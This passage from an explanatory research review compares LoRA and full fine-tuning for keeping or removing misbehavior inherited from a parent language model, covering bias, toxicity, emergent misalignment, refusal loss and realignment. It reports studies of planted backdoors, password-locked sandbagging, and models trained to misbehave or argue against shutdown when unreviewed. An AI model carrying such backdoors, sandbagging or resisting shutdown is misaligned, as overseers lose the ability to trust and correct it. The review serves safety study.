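A developer like the shop's doesn't know about the parent's fault, so they won't train against it. Ding and colleagues came closest to testing this situation when they trained language models on 50,000 Yelp reviews that gave little sign of the writer's gender. They had the models complete a sentence saying whether a man or a woman had written each review. An unbiased model would choose "man" and "woman" equally often. Training tended to reduce the parents' bias, and the LoRA models were no more biased than the fully fine-tuned ones.

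The result depends on how the researchers ask the question. When they used yes-or-no questions instead, the fully fine-tuned Llama-2 answered "Yes" for more than 99% of the reviews, and the LoRA version answered "No" for 99%. Reversing the meaning of the question didn't change these preferences, so the models were favoring a word. In a less careful experiment, this could have been mistaken for a large difference in gender bias.

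Biases from pretraining can survive full fine-tuning too. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 biases in judgment, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. They used high-rank LoRA to train two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's instruction data as well as their own. Models with the same parent had more similar biases than models trained on the same instruction data. Fully fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 and Mistral, made by other developers, showed the same pattern. These models weren't matched to the LoRA ones, so the study can't show which method preserves more bias.

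Behavior that a parent acquired later may be less durable. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) measured how often models gave toxic replies to 2,400 prompts. Google's instruction tuning had cut the rate for Gemma-2-2B from 6.6% to 0.6%. After LoRA training of the instruction-tuned model on 15,000 harmless instructions, the rate rose to 6.0%. Toxicity rose by at least 2.5 percentage points in five of the six models tested and fell slightly in the sixth.

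LoRA therefore didn't preserve the parent's good behavior. In Gemma-2-2B, the earlier toxicity seems to have been suppressed but recoverable. Gemma-2B's toxicity ended up at 8.8%, above the 5.0% it had before instruction tuning, so LoRA can do more than restore earlier behavior. There was no full fine-tuning for comparison.

The shop's parent model learned its misbehavior in a late and fairly brief round of training, as Gemma did its good behavior. If a behavior's durability depends on when the model learned it, the shop's LoRA training could weaken the reckless advice in the same way. But good behavior may be easier to lose than bad. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports that a planted bias against certain groups in Llama-2 7B weakened but persisted through many rounds of harmless fine-tuning.

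The effect also depends on the PEFT method and the parent model. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, trained 235 versions of four chat models on ordinary conversations. LoRA and IA3 generally disturbed safety and fairness less than prompt tuning and P-tuning did. Llama was fairly stable under the same methods that made Gemma much less safe. The comparison did not include full fine-tuning.

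### Changing a moderation policy

A parent model can also pass on its judgments about what people should be allowed to post. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026, *Alignment Inertia*) tested how easily a platform could change these judgments in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They first had each model decide whether to remove or allow each of 500 posts without a policy. They then tried to make the model more permissive (policy B) or stricter (policy C), either with written instructions or by training a rank-16 LoRA adapter on labeled examples.

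Their measure is the override success rate:

OSR = original decisions that changed / original decisions that the policy was meant to change

For policy C, the denominator is the number of posts the model originally allowed, and for policy B, it is the number the model originally removed. Alignment inertia is 1 − OSR, the share of those decisions that stayed the same.

On hate speech, written instructions for policy C changed 48.0% of Llama's decisions, while LoRA changed only 21.3%. For policy B, LoRA changed more decisions than written instructions did, 60.6% compared with 50.9%. Barreto and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can make a model's earlier decisions either easier or harder to override.

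But the denominator includes decisions that match the adapter's training labels. Policy C still allows posts that are neither hateful nor offensive, and these made up 99 of the 127 posts in Llama's denominator. An adapter that correctly allowed all 99 would have a low override rate. Policy B also still requires removing the most hateful posts.

The paper's results for each type of post make it possible to calculate the OSR of a model that followed every label:

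| Hate speech test | Written instructions | LoRA | Following every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, policy B | 50.9% | 60.6% | 60.9% |
| Llama, policy C | 48.0% | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| Mistral, policy B | 73.4% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Mistral, policy C | 58.1% | 11.6% | 16.3% |

In three of the four tests, LoRA's override rate is within one percentage point of the rate that perfect agreement with the labels would give. Matching totals could hide errors that cancel out, but for Llama under policy C, the adapter's agreement with its labels on 116 of the 127 posts rules out much of this. LoRA produced 34 fewer overrides than instructions did, 32 of them on posts that the labels allow. On the 28 posts that the labels remove, instructions changed 24 decisions and LoRA changed 22. The 26.7-point fall is therefore mostly a sign that the adapter learned its labels, not that it preserved the parent's judgment.

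The results on medical misinformation are harder to interpret. For Llama, LoRA raised the override rate from 10.2% to 45.2% under policy C and lowered it from 69.4% to 33.1% under policy B. Following every label would have given about 38% under policy C and about 45% under policy B. The policy C adapter must have removed some true claims that it should have allowed, and the policy B adapter still removed some claims that it should have allowed. Policy B had only 527 training examples instead of the planned 1,500, and most were labeled for removal.

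Barreto and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, and they note that it might override decisions that survive LoRA. In the prompt-safety experiment in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, LoRA (84.4%) and full fine-tuning (84.1%) were equivalent once each had a well-chosen learning rate. But the parent model performed no better than chance before training, so it had no moderation policy for either method to override.

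## Whether later training removes broad misalignment

After replicating the sleeper agents in Llama, the same researchers studied how well planted misbehavior survives untargeted training in general. Many of their model organisms, including many of their copies of organisms from earlier papers, stopped misbehaving after training as irrelevant as learning to talk like a pirate. They warn that if nearly any training removes a behavior, removing it with an elaborate technique is weak evidence for that technique.

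Their main experiments used models that misbehave only after a trigger, so the results apply to the shop's parent only by analogy. They planted 15 backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. With the trigger in the prompt, a model might insult the user, refuse to answer, mention cats or reply in Spanish. They then tracked how often the planted behavior appeared as training went on. They also tracked the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, to check that training hadn't ruined the model.

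### Which model organisms lasted

In the most fragile organisms, the misbehavior came from a system prompt rather than the weights. The prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before a conversation, told an ordinary model to misbehave when it saw the trigger. If the prompt stayed in place during pirate training, the behavior disappeared and the model's math performance fell only slightly. The researchers think the model learned to ignore a prompt that never changed. When they removed the prompt for training and restored it for testing, the behavior largely survived. But it disappeared after a different kind of training, which taught the model to answer normally when asked to talk like a pirate.

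Models trained to misbehave kept doing so for longer, especially those made by full fine-tuning. Backdoors planted with LoRA were much easier to remove than those planted by full fine-tuning, though raising the LoRA adapter's rank narrowed the gap. In the most resistant models, pirate training reduced the planted behavior by only about 25% on average before the model's mathematics score fell by 10%.

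In these experiments, the researchers planted the backdoor with either LoRA or full fine-tuning, but always used a rank-64 LoRA adapter for the later training. They therefore compared the two methods only for planting a behavior. The comparison could still matter to the shop, because Turner, Soligo and colleagues made some of their broadly misaligned models with adapters as small as rank 1. If the backdoor result carries over, parents like those would lose their misbehavior more easily than a parent fully fine-tuned to misbehave.

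How hard a backdoor was to remove also depended on the behavior it triggered. Some of the 15 backdoors resisted removal even when planted with LoRA, while others could be removed even when planted by full fine-tuning. Hostile behaviors seemed slightly harder to remove than friendly ones, but there were too few cases to be confident.

Another model organism, made from Qwen3-32B, deliberately gave wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. Later training restored its real ability more easily when its original training had included more examples with the password. The researchers' best guess is that practicing the good behavior keeps it easy to restore. Something similar may be true of emergent misalignment, since the Qwen models of Turner, Soligo and colleagues misbehaved in fewer than half of their replies and so kept practicing good behavior.

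To test whether later training simply erases whatever a model learned last, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and then fully fine-tuned it to talk like a pirate. The model retained most of the answers, so later training does not always erase what a model learned recently, although memorized answers may be easier to retain than a complex behavior.

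Misbehavior can also seem to disappear without further training. Another researcher noted that a model organism built to show gender bias didn't seem to show it on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. If the shop's assistant gives no reckless advice in testing, the shop should try the same prompts on the parent before concluding that its own training solved the problem.

### Training on good answers after a merge

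*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment on emergent misalignment that is closest to the shop's situation. Its prompts covered three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), which gave 12 sets. Each prompt had a good answer and a bad one. In one example, a user who feels well after nine months on an antidepressant asks about stopping. The bad answer encourages stopping at once, and the good one recommends tapering off with a doctor's help.

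The researchers first trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter on the bad answers from one set. They then merged it into the base model, attached a new adapter of the same size, and trained the new adapter on 4,100 good answers from one set. They repeated this for every pairing of a bad set with a good set in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B.

The shop would follow the same steps if it downloaded a merged model and trained an adapter on top, but its data would be different. Every example in the experiment's second stage shows the model giving careful answers, often about health or money, so that stage is realignment rather than untargeted training.

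Askin and colleagues tested the results by collecting four replies to each of 240 prompts on 29 subjects. They counted a reply as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. In most pairings the misalignment rate fell close to zero, whichever dataset had caused the misalignment, so a model that had learned to give bad medical advice could recover without training on good medical advice.

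In a related experiment, the researchers again merged the bad adapter and attached a new one, but they trained the new adapter by distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next word. The teacher was the original model, before any bad training. The table gives the student's exact rates of misaligned replies by subject, before and after it learned from the teacher's answers to the 240 broad prompts.

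| Model | Source of misalignment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical advice | 74.3% | 0.2% |
| | Medical critique | 72.6% | 0.1% |
| | Financial advice | 84.7% | 0.8% |
| | Financial critique | 69.6% | 0.3% |
| | Average | 75.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Medical advice | 75.5% | 0.4% |
| | Medical critique | 76.5% | 0.4% |
| | Financial advice | 70.0% | 1.0% |
| | Financial critique | 58.5% | 0.6% |
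| | Average | 70.1% | 0.6% |

The teacher mattered more than the training text. When the student learned the teacher's probabilities on the same bad answers that had misaligned it, Llama's average still fell to 3.3%. The paper lists an average of 0.4% for Qwen3, but all its Qwen3 figures for this condition match Llama's in the table above, so one set may be a copying error. Small differences near zero mean little, since the original Llama gave misaligned replies 6.7% of the time on a partly different set of prompts.

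These results are evidence against the idea that freezing the parent's weights makes LoRA preserve broad misalignment. The misbehavior was in the frozen weights, and a rank-32 adapter stopped it. But Askin and colleagues used LoRA at both stages, so the experiment doesn't show whether full fine-tuning would have worked better or worse.

### How far this applies to ordinary training data

The shop couldn't copy the distillation experiment because it has no aligned version of the parent to use as a teacher, and if it had one, it could build on that version instead.

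The training data also affect how much a student learns from its teacher. Askin and colleagues trained a clean Llama on a misaligned teacher's answers after filtering out any that looked harmful. Such a student can still pick up the teacher's misalignment, an effect called subliminal learning. The student's misalignment rate reached 57.6% after training on answers to the broad prompts, but only 25.6% after training on more than six times as many answers to mathematics problems. Askin and colleagues suggest that mathematics offers fewer opportunities for misaligned behavior.

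Neutral data can also pass on good behavior if the teacher is aligned. Askin and colleagues report that an aligned teacher restored alignment with every source of data they tried, including answers to mathematics problems, though at differing rates. But the shop's adapter would learn from conversations that no aligned teacher wrote or scored. Conversations about late parcels also give a model far fewer chances to practice good judgment than careful answers to questions about health, law or family life. The shop's training could therefore remove much less of the misalignment than these experiments did.

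Training also realigned models more fully than it misaligned them. Students of an aligned teacher ended up about as aligned as the teacher, while students of a misaligned teacher became only partly misaligned. Askin and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had extensive safety training before the brief training that misaligned them. If so, realignment may mostly restore earlier behavior, just as harmless training seems to have restored Gemma's earlier toxicity. A parent model that had never been aligned would have no aligned behavior to restore.

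### The effect of answer length

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question whether misaligned models recover as easily as they seem to. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They ran the experiment with a rank-1 adapter and with rank-32 adapters on all the usual matrices. At regular points in training, a judge model scored 50 replies to each of eight ordinary questions.

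In the initial results, misalignment dropped sharply after about 40 safe examples, and the model stayed aligned even when the risky advice returned to the training data. If taken at face value, this would mean that a small amount of good data both removes misalignment and protects the model from later harmful data.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the protection disappeared, and they could misalign a realigned model again. They saw similar trends with bad medical advice. They conclude that the difference in length largely explains the apparent rapid realignment.

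The paper's evidence for this conclusion is stronger on how long recovery lasts than on how fast it happens. It doesn't report how many safe examples the model needed once the lengths matched, and the relevant chart's caption still describes a trend of realignment. The paper also doesn't explain why length has this effect. One possibility is that the adapter quickly learns to write longer answers, which score better on alignment because they leave more room for warnings.

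This doesn't overturn the results of Askin and colleagues, who used 4,100 examples in their first experiment rather than 40, and measured the models' final behavior rather than how quickly they reached it. But they filtered those examples for alignment, coherence and duplication, not length, so differences in length could also have contributed to their results. Similarly, if the shop's assistant learns to reply in two polite sentences, its misalignment rate may change simply because its answers are shorter.

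### Restoring a model's refusals

Rao and colleagues also ran StrongREJECT, a test of whether a model helps with harmful requests, and found no strong sign of misalignment. Obeying harmful requests is a different problem from emergent misalignment, in which models give harmful answers to innocent questions, so research on one may not apply to the other.

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied obedience to harmful requests. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on answers to 390 harmful questions, merged the adapters into the models and then tried to restore safety with six methods. For four of these, LoRA, QLoRA, IA3 and AdaLoRA (a version of LoRA that gives more important matrices a higher rank), they trained the models to imitate safe answers. For DPO and ORPO, they used pairs of safer and less safe answers, and ORPO also trained the models to imitate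 the safer one. All six methods trained adapters, so the realignment experiments did not include full fine-tuning.

The researchers asked each model 1,900 harmful questions and measured the share that drew an unsafe answer. The original Llama gave unsafe answers to 35% of them and the original Gemma to 2%. After bad training with LoRA, Llama's rate was 74%. Gemma was much harder to corrupt, and only ORPO had a large effect, raising its rate to 80%.

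DPO generally restored the most safety in Llama, but it also notably lowered the model's average accuracy on tests of knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense. DPO lost its safety advantage on models misaligned with LoRA or QLoRA, and the shop's parent could be one of these. In the Gemma model misaligned with ORPO, LoRA, QLoRA, DPO and ORPO each restored some of the lost safety, while average accuracy stayed about the same.

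Realignment reduced the safety of some of the Llama models that IA3 or DPO had only mildly misaligned, and of Gemma models that had resisted the bad training. Zhang and colleagues point out that the preferred answer in a safety dataset is only safer than the rejected one and may still be unsafe. Imitating such answers could make a well-behaved model less safe.

The choice of safety data had a large effect. The results above come from 950 examples covering 19 kinds of harm. With a different set of 500 examples covering 10 kinds, the four imitation methods lowered the unsafe rate by at most 20 percentage points in Llama models misaligned with LoRA, QLoRA or AdaLoRA. In one case, training on this smaller set with LoRA also cut Llama's average ability score from 77.5 to 55.8. Part of the drop may be due to formatting, because LoRA had earlier made Llama answer 22% of the questions on a reading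 test in the wrong format, and the scoring counted those answers as errors.

Zhang and colleagues' repairs were much less complete than those of Askin and colleagues. The two teams studied different misbehavior and used different data, so it isn't clear which difference mattered more.

### Repeated rounds of training

Because different people may fine-tune a public model in turn, Zhang and colleagues also misaligned and realigned Llama five times in a row with ORPO, merging the adapter after each step. With the larger safety dataset, both the harmful training and the safety training gradually became somewhat less effective, and the safety training left more unsafe behavior in later rounds. The model's ability declined modestly.

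The smaller safety dataset did much worse. The first realignment lowered the unsafe rate only from 74% to 63%. In later rounds the rate settled at about 77%, and neither kind of training changed it much. Reversing the original harmful data, so that the model learned to prefer the refusals, worked best. But this didn't return the model to its starting point, and its effect also weakened over the rounds.

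One possible reason is that each merged adapter stays in the weights while the next one trains on top, so remnants of earlier training could build up over several generations of models. The experiment can't show whether adapters are the cause, because the researchers didn't repeat it with full fine-tuning, which might also leave remnants.

### Whether the behavior is erased

A misalignment rate near zero can mean that training only suppressed the behavior, as pirate training did with the sleeper agents. None of the realignment experiments on emergent misalignment tested whether further harmless training would bring the behavior back.

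To test whether misalignment remains in a repaired model, researchers can train both it and a clean model on a few bad examples and compare the results. The comparison is necessary because a clean model can also learn bad behavior quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that LoRA training on only 13 harmful examples greatly increased unsafe answers in Llama. Rao and colleagues misaligned a realigned model a second time, but that doesn't prove that any of the first misalignment remained.

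Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, developed a test of this kind. They trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the replies. For example, one copy failed to mention obvious dangers, and another argued against being shut down. For each copy, they also trained a control that behaved well under the same prompts. Ten kinds of adversarial prompting failed to distinguish the misbehaving copies from the controls, because they brought out the bad behavior about equally often in both.

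The researchers then trained each model for 100 steps on 450 blatant examples of the behavior, but updated only a randomly chosen 5% of its parameters. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behavior learned it more strongly than the control did. Updating 3 to 10% of the parameters worked best for most of the behaviors. With too few, neither model learns anything, and with too many, both learn so easily that the difference disappears.

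To compare behaviors that are harder or easier to learn, Kane and colleagues use a ratio:

R = e(p) / e(1)

Here e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behavior after training a fraction p of the trainable parameters, and e(1) is how strongly it shows it after training all of them. They calculated R for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the adapter's parameters trained, R was 0.64 for this behavior. R was zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that other researchers had not found in an extensive search of the model.

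The training examples don't have to match the hidden behavior exactly. In another experiment, the method used examples only on related topics and could still tell seven models with hidden behaviors apart from the original Qwen3-14B. One had learned to be skeptical of AI regulation, and the researchers tested it with examples that dismissed safety checks and urged companies to release AI quickly.

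The shop could use this method to compare its assistant with one that had the same refund training but a clean parent. It would train a small fraction of each model's parameters on examples of reckless advice. If its own assistant learned to give such advice faster, that would suggest the refund training had suppressed the parent's misalignment without erasing it. The shop would need to already suspect the problem and have a clean model for comparison, so the method is more practical for researchers than for most developers.

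Kane and colleagues have not tried the test on behavior that later training seemed to remove. Their models still misbehaved in some contexts, whereas a realigned model might not misbehave in any. They also haven't measured how often the test gives false alarms or misses a hidden behavior, so equal learning speeds wouldn't prove that a behavior was gone. Earlier work they cite found that a few training steps can bring back behavior that a model had supposedly unlearned. This makes it plausible that later training also suppresses misalignment rather than removing it.

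Harmful training became less effective over Zhang and colleagues' repeated rounds, which doesn't fit this picture neatly. If realignment had only suppressed the misbehavior, leaving it easy to restore, later harmful training might be expected to work at least as well as the first round. But they recorded only the rate of misbehavior at the end of each round, so the model could have relearned the behavior faster and still ended at a lower rate.

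### Direct comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning

No published experiment appears to have compared how much misalignment remains after LoRA and after full fine-tuning of the same broadly misaligned parent. The realignment experiments on Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma all used adapters. The closest comparison used the 8B sleeper agent, which misbehaved only when a trigger was present.

Results conflict on whether LoRA creates as much misalignment as full fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful training left Llama with an unsafe rate of 74% under either method, while Gemma's rate rose to 51% with full fine-tuning but only to 9% with LoRA. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports the opposite for emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B, which became broadly misaligned when trained on insecure code with low-rank LoRA but not with full fine-tuning.

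A method that is better at creating misalignment isn't necessarily better at removing it. But how a parent became misaligned could affect a comparison of removal methods, since backdoors planted with LoRA were easier to remove than those planted by full fine-tuning. An experiment on broad misalignment would therefore need parents made by each method that initially misbehave at similar rates, and would need to train copies of each parent with both methods.

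## How a small update can change behavior widely

LoRA does not always preserve a parent model's behavior, even though the parent's own weights stay fixed beneath the adapter. A parent that refuses dangerous requests may stop refusing them after LoRA training. In Gemma-2-2B, LoRA training on harmless instructions brought back most of the toxicity that Google's instruction tuning had removed, and harmful training data can undo far more.

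### Losing a parent's safety training

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models from different developers on harmful data to weaken their safety training. LoRA greatly increased unsafe answers in all but Gemma 2. The parents had very different safeguards, but the models that became unsafe ended up with similar rates of unsafe answers across ten kinds of harm. Zhang and colleagues think this pattern comes from the training data, which would mean that the parents' strengths and weaknesses no longer mattered much.

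The adapters changed refusals much more than abilities. LoRA lowered the four models' average score on knowledge and reasoning tests from 74.7 to 68.5, apparently because the models followed instructions slightly less well.

LoRA could still preserve good behavior better than full fine-tuning does, even if it loses much of that behavior. *SPQR* (2025) reports that LoRA training on harmless data generally weakened image generators' safety less than full fine-tuning did, and that the damage grew as the rank rose from 4 to 16. The paper's explanation is that harmless examples push the weights very little in the directions that matter for safety. Such small changes would protect a parent model's faults in the same way.

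In language models, the apparent effect on safety depends heavily on how researchers measure it. For *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for four chat models on harmless tasks, then asked each model 1,840 harmful questions. They used Llama Guard, a model that detects unsafe text, to classify the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers classified as unsafe when each model used the adapter that was most accurate on each new task.

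| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the parent) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| Math word problems | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| True-or-false questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in the other five. The two largest increases are probably misleading. Multiple-choice training taught the Qwen models to answer with a single letter, and they began to answer harmful questions that way too. Llama Guard judged many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

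Measured safety also depended on the amount of training and the choice of questions. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes through the data, then improved. After training on math problems, the larger Llama model looked safer than its parent on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. These results show how unstable the measurements are. Vishnubhotla and colleagues didn't test full fine-tuning, so their results can't establish whether it preserves more safety than parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

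### Changing refusals with a rank-1 adapter

A small adapter can also add good behavior. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, often get worse at reasoning when developers train them to refuse harmful requests. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tested whether LoRA avoids this loss. They trained three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals, using either full fine-tuning or rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices.

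Full fine-tuning and LoRA made the models about equally safe. Full fine-tuning lowered their scores in mathematics, science and programming, while the LoRA models stayed close to their original scores, with slight drops in a few cases. In the 14-billion-parameter model, adapters on one of the three MLP matrices in 16 of the 48 layers did nearly as well as adapters on every layer, as long as the 16 layers were in the middle of the model.

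Full fine-tuning changed many more directions than refusals seem to require. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured this with the stable rank of the update, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank is 50 for a matrix with 50 equal singular values and close to 1 for a matrix with one dominant singular value. In most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, the full fine-tuning update had a stable rank of about 40 to 100.

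They explain the result with a linear model that has learned a base task (here, reasoning) and then learns a new one (refusing). The two tasks depend on perpendicular input directions, so the new task's data contain only faint noise in the base task's directions. This noise has nothing to do with the right answers. Full fine-tuning that runs for long enough therefore removes the weights that respond to it, and these are the weights the base task needs. A LoRA adapter uses its few directions for the new task first, and can damage the base task only with the rank it has left over. Under their assumptions, the error on the base task is then at most about

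C × Δ / d

Δ is the adapter's spare rank, d is the stable rank of the base task's weights, and C is the error of a model that has completely lost the base task. With a spare rank of 2 and a stable rank of 100, the error would be at most about 2% of C. The linear model overstates the harm from full fine-tuning, because real fine-tuning usually stops well before erasing all it could.

The formula suggests that LoRA may not always preserve misalignment. An ability spread over many directions should survive a small adapter, but a single spare direction in the adapter could be enough to remove a behavior that depends on only one or two. Misalignment may be that concentrated in some parent models, since rank-1 adapters can create broad misalignment. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test this.

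LoRA lost its advantage when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests and measured how well it still followed ordinary instructions. They suggest that following instructions depends on fewer directions than reasoning does, but they didn't measure this, and the model was also much smaller than the others. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also argues that LoRA preserves a model's general performance better than full fine-tuning does during safety training.

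### Broad misalignment from insecure code

An adapter can also introduce misbehavior that neither the parent nor the training examples show openly. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no mention of the security flaws. They trained some copies with rank-32 LoRA and others with full fine-tuning, then asked them eight open-ended questions unrelated to code.

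In the chat version of Qwen, 3.41% of replies were coherent but misaligned after LoRA training, compared with 0.34% after full fine-tuning. In the base version, which has had no chat training, the rates were 1.84% and 0.06%. Drake and Eberstadt also trained control models on secure answers to the same requests. Compared with these controls, training on insecure code raised the chat model's misalignment by 3.31 percentage points with LoRA (interval 0.84 to 6.28) and by 0.16 points with full fine-tuning, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. Full fine-tuning gave similarly low rates in all four repeated runs.

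The fully fine-tuned models often answered ordinary questions with code, so they had fewer chances to give misaligned answers. To check whether this hid misalignment, Drake and Eberstadt asked a fully fine-tuned coding version of Qwen to reason before answering. The share of replies in prose rose from about 26% to about 90%, but no more than 1.8% of the coherent ones were misaligned.

The learning rates are a more serious problem. Drake and Eberstadt used 1 × 10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, although LoRA's best rate is usually about ten times higher than full fine-tuning's. Their version of LoRA multiplies the update by α/√r instead of α/r, which at their settings is about 11 instead of 2. This partly makes up for LoRA's low learning rate.

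For full fine-tuning, they also tried learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and up to three passes through the data. At most 1.6% of coherent prose replies were misaligned in any of these runs, so the low rate of misalignment after full fine-tuning doesn't depend on one particular setting. They did no such search for LoRA, and they didn't train the LoRA and fully fine-tuned models to equal performance on the coding task. A better-tuned adapter might have learned to write insecure code with either less or more misalignment.

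### Opposite movement along the persona direction

Drake and Eberstadt looked for an explanation in the models' activations, the vectors of numbers that pass between layers. They averaged the activations for misaligned replies, did the same for aligned replies, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, P, is a direction associated with a misaligned "persona," or character. For each fine-tuned model, they then calculated the drift Δ, which is its average activations minus its parent's on a fixed set of prompts. The cosine

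cos(Δ, P)

is positive if training moved the model toward the misaligned persona and negative if it moved the model away.

After training on insecure code, the cosine was positive for LoRA (+0.11 in the chat model and +0.15 in the base model) and negative for full fine-tuning (−0.10 and −0.07). These are small parts of the total drift, but their magnitudes are well above the roughly 0.014 typical of two random directions in Qwen's 5,120-dimensional activation space. Among LoRA models, the cosine fell from +0.17 at rank 1 to +0.05 at rank 64 but never became negative, so full fine-tuning doesn't behave simply like LoRA with a very high rank.

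One proposed explanation is that LoRA strengthens a direction the parent model already has for a careless or malicious character. Such a character would be more likely to write insecure code, so strengthening the direction lowers the training loss with only a small update. It would also affect replies on unrelated subjects such as money or marriage. Under this explanation, full fine-tuning can change enough weights to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, without strengthening that direction.

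Several measurements fit this account. LoRA's weight changes were 3.7 times as concentrated on the persona direction as expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. Broad misalignment stayed at or below 0.75% at every checkpoint of full fine-tuning, so the model doesn't seem to have adopted the persona early and dropped it later.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the chat model away from the persona almost as far as insecure code did (average cosines of −0.065 and −0.073). This shift therefore seems to come from full fine-tuning itself rather than from how it learns insecure code. Before training, pushing the activations toward the persona lowered the loss on insecure code, but it lowered the loss on secure code about 70% as much. Much of the supposed shortcut therefore helps with writing either kind of code.

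Limited storage is also unlikely to force LoRA to use a shortcut. By Thinking Machines Lab's estimate, even a rank-1 adapter on every layer could hold the information in 6,000 short examples. Low rank may instead affect which solution training finds first.

The persona direction influences behavior. In a Qwen model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing the direction from the activations lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But when the researchers pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona during training on bad medical advice, its misalignment rose from 24% to 50%. They think training compensated by strengthening the persona. Suppressing such a direction during training could therefore make misalignment worse.

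### Other training data, models and ranks

Full fine-tuning on openly harmful data also causes broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt's chat model gave misaligned replies 22% of the time after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Averaged over the chat and base versions, the rate was 13.9% for risky financial advice and 6.4% for dangerous sports tips. Drake and Eberstadt did not train a LoRA model on the medical data, but Turner, Soligo and colleagues had used LoRA to train 32-billion-parameter models on these kinds of advice, and those models were also broadly misaligned.

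*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* tested whether LoRA's restricted updates cause emergent misalignment and found that full fine-tuning produces it too. After one pass through the data, up to 36% of fully fine-tuned Qwen-14B's replies were misaligned. Gemma-3-12B was harder to misalign and needed three passes to reach about 10%.

A very small update can be enough to make a model misaligned. Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained a single rank-1 adapter on one MLP matrix in one of Qwen-14B's 48 layers, using a higher learning rate and scaling factor than usual. The rate of misaligned replies reached 9.5% after training on sports tips, 16% after medical advice and 21.5% after financial advice. More than 99.5% of the replies were still coherent.

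The effect of rank is much less clear. Drake and Eberstadt ran each rank once and found that misalignment from insecure code fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, misalignment stayed at about 2% or less at every rank, so the pattern doesn't hold even within one model family.

In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a post from the research organization FAR.AI, Cundy (2025) started from a similar idea about personas but predicted a different pattern. Cundy expected the model to learn too little at very low ranks to become misaligned, to learn the coding task properly at high ranks, and to change in character at intermediate ranks. Cundy trained the coding version of Qwen2.5-32B at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three runs at each. The model got better at writing insecure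 code as the rank rose, while misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50.

This is weak evidence for the idea. Misalignment was only about 2%, and most of the effect came from two questions, one about making a quick buck and one about granting a wish. Other questions showed different patterns. Some misalignment also remained at the highest ranks. Cundy notes that this should not happen if limited capacity were the only cause. Cundy's hardware had too little memory to run full fine-tuning for comparison.

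*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) found the opposite of Drake and Eberstadt's trend, with misalignment rising steadily as the rank increased from 4 to 128, in one run per condition. Full fine-tuning on dangerous data caused misalignment of 17 to 37% in all 24 conditions, so low rank seems to have limited the misalignment in these experiments. Drake and Eberstadt point out that full fine-tuning on insecure code has also misaligned GPT-4o. They suggest that insecure code may be closer to a misaligned persona in that model, but they could not measure this.

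These results don't support a general rule that low-rank training is either safer or riskier. Drake and Eberstadt's contrast is best read as a finding about Qwen2.5-32B and insecure code.

### Acquiring a backdoor and removing one

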